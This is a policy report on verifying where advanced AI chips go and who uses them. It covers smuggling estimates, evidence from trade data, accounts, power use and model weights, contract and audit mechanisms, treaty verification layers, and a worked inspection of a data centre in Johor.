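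A surge in trade is weaker evidence of smuggling than a mismatch. Tom's Hardware reports that Taiwan's computer exports to Malaysia reached $1.87 billion in March 2025, up from $402 million a year earlier and $3.4 million in March 2023. Smuggling could explain the jump, but so could the large data centres Malaysia was building at the time.

Customs officers can inspect a shipment's contents directly, while statisticians cannot. On 15 October 2026, Malaysian officers found 30 servers with AI chips at Kuala Lumpur's airport. The servers were worth over $12 million and had been declared as ordinary electronic goods. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips* adds that officials link the same network to at least five cases worth over $25 million. Those cases account for less than 1 percent of the $3.2 billion discrepancy.

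Chinese buyers also publish some of their plans. Fakti.bg reports that Reuters reviewed more than 150 tenders, investment plans, contracts and company documents and found projects linked to restricted NVIDIA chips worth over 23 billion yuan, about $3.2 billion. This figure's match with the trade discrepancy is probably a coincidence, because planned projects may never receive their chips.

### Accounts, electricity and satellite images

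A company that refuses to answer questions may still have to file accounts. Khaleej Times reported that Megaspeed's assets rose from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024, and its revenue from zero to $294 million. At $2.50 per chip-hour, about 13,400 chips rented all year would earn that revenue. If most of the assets were GPUs at $34,000 each, the average implied by Bloomberg's import figures, Megaspeed would have had well over 80,000 of them. The simplest innocent explanation for the gap is that most of the GPUs arrived late in the year, which delivery records could confirm.

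The accounts also show only $844,555 of cash spent on investments in 2024. A company can acquire $3 billion of equipment without paying cash upfront by leasing it or buying it on credit. One known creditor is the Alibaba subsidiary to which Speedmatrix pledged its equipment.

Electricity use puts an upper limit on how many chips can be running at full load. The 256 servers in Johor need about 2.6 megawatts at full load, so they can't all be running at that level if the hall draws one megawatt. The utility's figures won't show whether the rest are idle or missing. Power use may also suggest where to look for a large number of chips. Megaspeed's 50,000 unexplained GPUs would need about 90 megawatts before cooling if they were Blackwells, assuming each draws 1.8 kilowatts, including its share of the server's power.

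A new 90-megawatt site would be hard to hide from satellites. Epoch AI estimates the capacity of large data centres partly by counting cooling units in satellite images. But the images don't show whether the chips inside are NVIDIA's or Huawei's, and nobody would notice 50,000 GPUs spread over thirty existing buildings.

### Whistleblowers

An employee can name a customer, whose identity does not appear in satellite images or customs records. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a Senate bill introduced in 2025, proposed paying whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the fines that result from their reports of export violations. Such a payment could persuade a salesperson to come forward even when doing so would end their career.

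Insiders may also be mistaken or have a grudge, so investigators need a way to check their accounts. Much of the public evidence on DeepSeek's chips comes from unnamed people speaking to journalists, and nobody outside the newsroom can question them. A tip that includes serial numbers is far more useful, because the server maker can trace them.

### Chips produced against chips accounted for

In principle, an analyst could take all the chips NVIDIA has made, subtract those with known owners and treat the remainder as possibly smuggled. NVIDIA could do this fairly well from its own records, but outsiders have to estimate even the total. Epoch AI divides NVIDIA's revenue among its chip models, based largely on what the company says when it reports earnings, and then uses estimated prices to calculate how many of each it shipped.

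The errors in these estimates are large compared with the amount of smuggling. In April 2026, Epoch AI found that it had not subtracted Oracle's chips from its "Other" category. The correction removed computing power equal to about one million H100s, which was 5 percent of the estimated world total and more than Epoch AI's central estimate of all the chips smuggled into China.

### Inferring the chip from a published model

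Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the research group Unemployment Labs, published a different kind of evidence on 12 November 2026. He examined finished AI models that anyone can download and inferred which type of GPU had created their first version.

A model consists largely of weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Before training starts, software sets them to random-looking values. PyTorch, the most widely used training software, generates these values from a starting number called a seed. The same seed always gives the same sequence. The GPU divides the work of generating the values among many parallel threads, and the number of threads depends on how many processing units the chip has.

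In a simplified example from Kasanmascheff's *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips*, the first of 48 workers fills positions 1, 49 and 97, while the first of 40 workers fills positions 1, 41 and 81. The same seed therefore leaves the same numbers in different places on different chips. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained using* lists the relevant counts: 132 processing units on Hopper chips such as the H100 SXM, 148 on the B200 and B300, and 152 on the GB200 and GB300.

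Training overwrites most of a model's starting weights, but some survive, such as those for symbols that never appeared in the training data. DePue searched about six trillion combinations of seed and chip layout for ones that reproduced those surviving weights. With so many guesses, some will fit fairly well by luck, so he tested the best ones on weights he had kept out of the search. He estimated that the best accidental match would be about 8 standard deviations above chance. The best matches for the Chinese models ranged from 49 to 1,385 standard deviations above chance.

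He also ran the software on real chips. A B300 reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows of weights from DeepSeek-V4-Flash exactly, and an H100 reproduced none. *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026) reports that another 16 rows matched closely and that training had partly changed the remaining eight. For the older DeepSeek-V3, the H100 reproduced all 57,344 surviving values and the B300 failed.

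DePue tested the method on 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and its result matched the disclosure every time (Financial Express' *Nvidia’s export-restricted chips, China’s AI rise*). This is a good result, but the sample is small. A method that was wrong 12 percent of the time would still get all 24 right about one time in twenty.

He found Blackwell patterns in six models released since April 2026:

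| Model | Developer | Matching chips |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | DeepSeek | B200 or B300 |
| MiniMax-M3 | MiniMax | B200 or B300 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | GB200 or GB300 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | GB200 or GB300 |
| Kimi K3.1-Pro | Moonshot AI | GB200 or GB300 |
| Ling-3.1-flash | Ant Group | GB200 or GB300 |

Moonshot built Kimi K3.1-Pro from K3, so the six models may represent only five large training runs. DePue estimates that those five runs needed about 12,000 Blackwells, assuming that the chips that created the starting values also did the training. He has little confidence in such figures, and his range for V4-Flash alone is 250 to 4,500 GPUs.

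AMD's MI300X chip can produce the same layouts if someone switches off half or slightly more of its 304 processing units. DePue ruled this out for V4-Flash because AMD and NVIDIA chips round some calculations differently. Of the 377 surviving values that could distinguish the two, 363 matched NVIDIA and none matched AMD. He considers AMD very unlikely for the other five but has not excluded it.

The results have had little independent checking so far. DePue says senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, whom he has not named, confirmed them, according to Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI*. As of mid-November, no outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical GPUs.

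### Why the weights cannot tell smuggled from rented

A B300 in Shanghai and a B300 in Johor have the same 148 processing units, so the same seed produces identical weights on both. The weights also don't depend on who owns the chip or who rents it. According to DePue's report, as quoted in The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips*, the findings "do not establish where the chips were located" or "how access was obtained".

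In July 2026 the White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios alleged that Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3, had acquired servers with GB300s and had also used GB300s in Thailand. According to Tom's Hardware, The Information's sources said that Moonshot had trained K3 on Blackwells in the data centres of two Chinese firms. The pattern in K3's weights is consistent with the chips having been used in either country. The location matters because smuggling the chips into China would have broken US export law, while renting them in Thailand may have been legal at the time.

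The method would reveal even less about the H100s in Johor, because the H100 SXM shares its pattern with the H200 and the H800, and China could legally buy the H800 until October 2023. If a tenant's Chinese parent trained a model in Johor and published it, the weights would also be consistent with training on H800s that the parent might lawfully own in China.

A developer who knows about the method can also defeat it easily by creating the starting values on another chip or overwriting the unused weights before publication, or it can keep the weights private. DePue found no recognisable pattern in the later DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, though this does not prove that anyone removed one. The method is probably most useful for models released before November 2026, and as a reason to ask their developers for rental contracts.

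### How much compute has been smuggled

Estimates of smuggling count chips in H100-equivalents, which convert other chips into H100s by their peak 8-bit speed. Epoch AI's central estimate is that smugglers took 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through 2025. It estimated the trade from both the sellers' side and the buyers' side.

On the export side, Epoch AI added up the publicly alleged cases, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It lowered that total to account for allegations that may be false and chips that may never have arrived, then scaled it up for undetected cases, assuming that reporters and prosecutors had found about a quarter of the total. This gave an estimate of 530,000. On the Chinese side, it multiplied the likely number of sellers by the likely sales of each and added an allowance for buyers who didn't use a dealer, which gave 700,000.

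The two figures agree closely, which is somewhat reassuring, but both depend on guesses. The one-quarter detection rate draws on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, and Epoch AI gives a range of 10 to 80 percent. Supermicro and Megaspeed also make up nearly nine tenths of the alleged cases, and for Megaspeed the true figure could be zero.

CNAS estimated about 140,000 chips for 2024. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* built on that figure to reach 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, and Epoch AI used CNAS's assumptions about Chinese sellers, so the three estimates are not fully independent. They are also sensitive to news. The Supermicro indictment alone raised ChinaTalk's median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000.

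The chip research firm SemiAnalysis has a higher estimate, that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted NVIDIA hardware has reached China. Tom's Hardware converts this into 1.5 million B200s or 2.1 million H200s by counting only the power each chip draws. If the 1.5 gigawatts includes the rest of the server, it equals about 1.2 million H200s, which is within Epoch AI's range. SemiAnalysis has not published the number of chips.

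| Source | What it counts | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | Chips smuggled in 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| ChinaTalk | Smuggled through 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Smuggled through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| ChinaTalk | Rented through the cloud | 1.03 million H100-equivalents | 600,000 to 1.8 million |

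### How much compute is rented

None of the smuggling estimates includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk estimated those separately by listing known and suspected projects, giving each a range of possible sizes and running a simulation over the ranges. The largest source of uncertainty is a cluster in Johor that Oracle built for ByteDance, TikTok's parent company. ChinaTalk then applied a multiplier to account for projects it had not discovered, but the multiplier is little more than a guess.

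To check a total reached by counting chips, a colleague estimated China's total computing power from the work its AI companies do. ChinaTalk reports that his estimate was about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, almost the same as the chip count. The two did not compare figures until they had finished, but he concedes that both could be wrong by similar amounts.

If the central estimates are right, Chinese companies rent about 50% more AI compute than smugglers have brought into China. Inspections and location checks would then be unable to address the larger part of the problem.

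The estimate could also be far too low. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* starts from all the compute that American AI companies are not known to be renting, and concludes that Chinese companies could have access to between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The author thinks the lower figure is more likely. The big cloud companies could use their billing records to narrow that range, but none of the four largest American ones would tell ChinaTalk what share of their compute serves companies headquartered in China.

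## Assembling the checks into one procedure

A verifier can't settle every question about compute with one check, and running every check would waste resources on information it doesn't need. An export authority and a lender should choose different checks, even for the same servers.

| Verifier | Question that matters most | Evidence that is usually enough | What it can skip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export authority | Who uses the chips, and whether there are undeclared ones | Matching customer records from several firms, daily location checks and surprise visits | Which lender has the first claim |
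| Lender | Who owns the chips, and who else has a claim on them | The server maker's list, a register search, the operator's acknowledgement and tests of sampled servers | The names of small tenants |
| Customer with data-residency duties | Where its own work runs | An attestation report tied to the provider's building, an outside audit and a contractual promise | Title, loans and other tenants |
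| Treaty inspector | Whether the declaration is complete | Chip production and sales records, inspections and several independent checks on use | Title and loans |

An export authority has more effective ways to check where chips are than who uses them or for what. Of the ten checks that IAPS rates, only on-site inspections, signal timing and requests to mail back randomly chosen chips get the top rating for effectiveness, and all three establish location. IAPS rates no check on users or uses above medium, even though Chinese companies probably rent more chips than smugglers bring into China. To verify location, IAPS suggests using signal timing continuously, video periodically, and visits for high-risk exports or suspicious results. To verify users, the authority has to compare customer records, and its investigators should spend most of their time on this.

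A lender should finish its checks before it pays out the loan. It can mostly ignore tenants, but it still has to consider export law. Greenberg Traurig's *Navigating GPU Export Controls and AI Use Restrictions in Data Center Operations* (2025) warns that GPUs can carry the "taint" of an export violation, so that later transfers may also break the law. A lender that seized such chips might be unable to sell them, so it should read the export documents and ask about the largest tenants.

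The hospital that must keep its records in Malaysia has the easiest task if it trusts its cloud provider. But knowing where a chip is doesn't establish where the provider keeps backups or which country its engineers log in from, so the contract has to cover both.

A treaty inspector has to look beyond declared sites. IAPS notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency's reliance on inspecting particular facilities contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme. An inspector who can't account for everything can still check whether the gap is large enough to matter, as Scher and Thiergart describe. In Johor, the reseller's 536 unexplained H100s could supply about 1.16 million chip-hours in three months. Even at full 16-bit speed, that is about 4 × 10^24 operations, or 4 percent of the 10^26 at which the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule began to control models. An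 inspector enforcing that limit could tolerate one such gap, but 25 under the same owner would be enough to reach it.

### Contract terms for the whole chain

Most checks need someone's permission, which the verifier should secure in advance. Five terms do most of the work.

| Term | Who can enforce it | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Every sub-contractor accepts the same audit rights | Each firm, against its own customer | At the first firm that leaves the term out of its next contract |
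| No subletting without notice | The operator against the reseller, and the reseller against its tenants | When a tenant simply shares its login |
| Records kept by chip identifier | The lender or leasing company by contract, or BIS through a licence condition | When the operator falsifies or deletes its logs |
| Notice before a chip moves | The lender and leasing company | When the operator moves chips secretly |
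| Suspension for refusing a check | The operator, which controls the logins | When the operator prefers to keep the rent |

The main legal difficulty is that a contract generally binds only the firms that signed it. The operator in Johor can sue the reseller for failing to pass on the audit clause, but it can't use that contract to make a tenant disclose its records. Each tenant should therefore sign a short undertaking directly with an independent auditor. The auditor could then inspect the tenant without revealing the reseller's customers to the operator, which competes with the reseller for them.

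BIS can make such terms a condition of a licence, even though it doesn't sign the contracts itself. It has already done so for some sales to China, under the January 2026 rule that requires buyers to screen their own customers. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) describes how that rule replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review. Licensees must also document downstream users and restrict resale, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026). BIS also requires data centres in its Validated End User programme, which approves trusted buyers in advance, to keep inventory logs and report twice a year. IAPS points out that BIS's ordinary record-keeping rules don't cover such logs.

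Suspension is the strongest of the five terms because the operator can use it without going to court. Greenberg Traurig also recommends letting a data centre end the contract for a breach and demand the remaining rent at once. With two years left, the reseller would owe up to $67 million at $2.50 per chip-hour. A reseller that owns no chips probably couldn't pay that, so a deposit of three months' rent, about $8.4 million, would deter it more.

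Greenberg Traurig suggests having customers periodically recertify what they use the chips for. These certificates are weak evidence because, as *Trust, But Verify…Therein Lies the Rub* (2024) points out, they are the customer's own statements, and someone evading export controls will not admit it.

The operator has good reason to insist on these terms, because it typically wouldn't be protected from liability if the reseller failed to collect information. Chip and server makers are under less pressure. According to IAPS, they aren't responsible for what happens after a distributor resells their products unless they knew that the distributor intended to divert them, though they may not deliberately avoid finding out.

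### Accredited private auditors

Somebody also has to exercise the audit rights. Onni Aarne and Erich Grunewald, in *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, point out that BIS has a single export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. They propose that for-profit auditors do much of the auditing. Importers of certain goods would have to hire a BIS-accredited auditor. BIS would approve each auditor's plan and could penalise an auditor that failed to carry it out. No such accreditation system exists yet.

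Aarne and Grunewald estimate that 70 inspections a month per million chips would give a 95 percent chance of detecting a random chip's diversion within six months. They put the cost at $2.5 million a year, or about $3,000 per inspection. The per-inspection figure seems low for a visit with functional tests, but even at $10,000 per inspection the programme would cost only $8.40 per chip each year.

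The detection rate is a bigger concern because it assumes that auditors visit large sites more often. If visits were proportional to the number of chips, the site in Johor would receive 1.7 visits a year and have only a 58 percent chance of a visit in any six-month period. Smugglers would prefer small sites, so BIS should set a minimum number of visits for each one.

BIS would also have to decide what happens when an auditor follows its plan and still misses a warehouse of replicas. The auditor would have a good defence, so it matters a great deal how demanding the plans are. A lender that wants to rely on the same audit should have the auditor address the report to the lender. In English law, for example, a company's auditor generally owes no duty of care to outside investors who rely on its report.

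The proposal's main weakness, which financial audit shares, is that auditors who report a problem may lose the client paying them. Arthur Andersen earned more from consulting for Enron in 2000 than from auditing it. After Enron collapsed, Congress barred auditors from most consulting for their audit clients, required lead partners to rotate and created the PCAOB to inspect auditors, but companies still pay their own auditors.

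A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested a more radical remedy. Industrial plants there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that auditors reported 7 percent of plants above the limit for particulates, when the true figure was 59 percent. For plants in the treatment group, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had independent agencies repeat some of the measurements (3ie, 2019). In the second year, these auditors also earned a bonus for accuracy. The auditors in the treatment group reported more truthfully, and the plants reduced their pollution.

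BIS could do the same by charging importers a fee and assigning their auditors by lot. This would reduce the price competition that Aarne and Grunewald want, but at these prices an auditor's honesty matters more than a lower fee. Prosecutors in the Supermicro case allege that a manager arranged a "friendly" auditor, which would be much harder under random assignment. Repeat inspections would have to follow within hours, because an operator can return borrowed servers the next day. They would also need staff. *When Oversight Findings Lead to More Oversight* (Salehi, 2026) discusses a Commerce Department audit which found that officials weren't consistently verifying where controlled exports to China ended up.

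### Why a second check may add little

Two auditors who read the same falsified log will make the same mistake. Suppose 100 data centre operators are hiding a prohibited customer, and a check catches 80. Of the 20 it misses, 15 escape because they falsified their records and five for unrelated reasons, such as a careless auditor.

If a second check uses different evidence and also catches 80 percent, it will miss only four of the 20 operators that the first check missed. If it relies on the same records, it will miss all 15 operators that falsified them and will probably catch most of the other five. When an operator passes one check, there is a 2.2 percent chance that it is hiding a customer (20 of the 920 that pass). Passing an independent second check reduces this to 0.4 percent. Passing a second check of the same records reduces it only to 1.7 percent, and further checks of those records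 can't bring it below 1.6 percent.

In Johor, the operator's customer list and job logs share this weakness because the operator writes both. The tenants' bank payments would be a better second source. Signal timing and remote attestation also overlap, since a smuggler who copied a chip's key could defeat both.

### Six layers for an international agreement

Baker and colleagues propose verifying AI treaties through layers of checks designed to work independently. The inspector has four tasks: confirm that declared computing happened as described, confirm that it followed the rules, look for undeclared computing in known data centres, and look for it in hidden ones. Each layer is a set of similar methods that covers all four tasks, so it could in principle verify compliance without the others.

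A state that wants to cheat will look for the weakest part of the procedure. If inspectors have a 90 percent chance of detecting a false declaration but a 30 percent chance of finding a hidden cluster, their overall chance of catching the state is roughly 30 percent, and better checks on declared chips won't raise it.

| Layer | How it works | How well it suits a commercial cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | The chip runs only approved system software and logs its work | Covers every tenant's work, but the operator could tamper with the chips |
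| Network taps | Devices intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | Could reveal that two tenants are training one model, if tenants declare their work |
| Sensors | Power readings indicate total computing, and trusted computers repeat samples of the declared work | The operator can host the sensors, but tenants must supply the code and data |
| Whistleblowers | Employees report violations | Those who know the machines and those who know the tenants work for different firms |
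| Interviews | Inspectors question employees and look for inconsistencies | Firms in countries outside the treaty can refuse |
| National intelligence | States use their own spies and intercepts | Needs no firm's consent, but other states may be unable to check the evidence |

The three layers that depend on employees and intelligence are closest to ready. Whistleblower programmes have a good precedent in the US programme for securities violations, which has helped generate over $6 billion in penalties in a decade, according to IAPS's *Issue Brief* on the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act. Baker and colleagues expect that states could evade the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access to data centres can often substitute for immature technology in the meantime.

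Resale complicates this scheme. Baker and colleagues cover only large-scale computing, but they count scattered chips together if one organisation controls them. The 1,000 chips in Johor might be too few to be covered on their own, but they would be covered if the same parent rented thousands more elsewhere. Inspectors would therefore need to know the ultimate parent of even fairly small tenants.

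The other problem is deciding whether to blame the cloud provider or its customer for a violation. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring providers to report violations, so that a provider's silence would indicate complicity. That works when the provider knows its customers, but an honest provider that sees only a reseller could miss a violation and look complicit. The treaty should therefore require resellers to report too.

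### The Johor chain from start to finish

Suppose BIS wants to know whether the data centre in Johor needs a licence, and the operator and the Malaysian government have agreed to inspections. BIS marks a conclusion "proved" if its inspectors observed the fact or if firms confirmed it against their own interests. A conclusion is "supported" if independent evidence favours it but doesn't rule out a realistic alternative, and "only asserted" if the only evidence is the word of a firm that benefits from it.

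BIS starts with sources that won't alert the operator. The server maker supplies the serial numbers of 256 servers and 2,048 GPUs, along with the name of the first buyer. The distributor's invoices and bank records show that the leasing company paid in full.

Inspectors then arrive with two hours' notice. They find all 256 serial numbers, choose 52 servers at random and test all eight GPUs in each, all of which work. They also copy the job logs and repair records before anyone can edit them. The operator has replaced 11 GPUs in the past year. IAPS cites a replacement rate of about 0.45 percent a year at an American supercomputing centre. At that rate the Johor site would replace about nine, so 11 is unremarkable. Before leaving, the inspectors fit their own power meter to the servers' supply. The operator also installs software that lets a landmark server in Singapore time the GPUs' replies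 every day.

The logs link 1,536 GPUs to the reseller's account. When the operator threatens to suspend the account, the reseller names the two tenants and produces their contracts. Company registers list the same Chinese parent for both tenants, and each confirms in writing that it rents 500 GPUs. BIS can accept 1,000 GPUs as a minimum, because neither the reseller nor the tenants would gain by inventing a connection that triggers a licence requirement. The true number could be higher, since all three firms would gain by hiding more GPUs.

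The reseller says its other 536 GPUs, in 67 servers, are idle. The inspectors' meter shows an average draw of 2.5 megawatts. The remaining 189 servers can draw at most about 1.93 megawatts, at 10.2 kilowatts each, which leaves at least 0.57 megawatts for the 67 servers, or about 8.5 kilowatts each. If an idle server draws 2.5 kilowatts, at least 53 of the 67 must be working. The reseller then says that a Malaysian start-up uses them, but can't produce a contract.

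| Conclusion | Mark | What would strengthen it |
|---|---|---|
| 256 servers with the right serial numbers were in Johor on the day | Proved | Nothing further needed |
| All 2,048 GPUs are genuine and working | Supported | Testing the other 204 servers |
| The GPUs stay near Johor between visits | Supported | Another surprise visit |
| The leasing company owns the servers | Supported | A chip registry with legal force |
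| One Chinese group rents at least 1,000 GPUs | Proved | Nothing further needed |
| The group rents no more than 1,000 | Only asserted | The parent's payment records |
| Most of the "idle" servers are working | Proved | Nothing further needed |
| A Malaysian start-up uses them | Only asserted | A contract, payments and the start-up's own confirmation |
| The operator has no linked site serving the group | Only asserted | Network records and visits to its other sites |

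BIS can act without resolving every row. The 1,000 GPUs exceed the licence threshold unless the rule counts each subsidiary separately. BIS can therefore tell the operator to apply for a licence or reduce the group's access. It can also refuse to approve more chips for the site until the reseller proves who uses the other 536.

The lender would draw a different conclusion from the same table. It can be fairly confident that its collateral exists, but not that the collateral is pledged only once, because BIS had no reason to check for a second pledge. Before relying on these results, the lender would need to search for other claims on the collateral and get the operator to acknowledge the lender's claim in writing.
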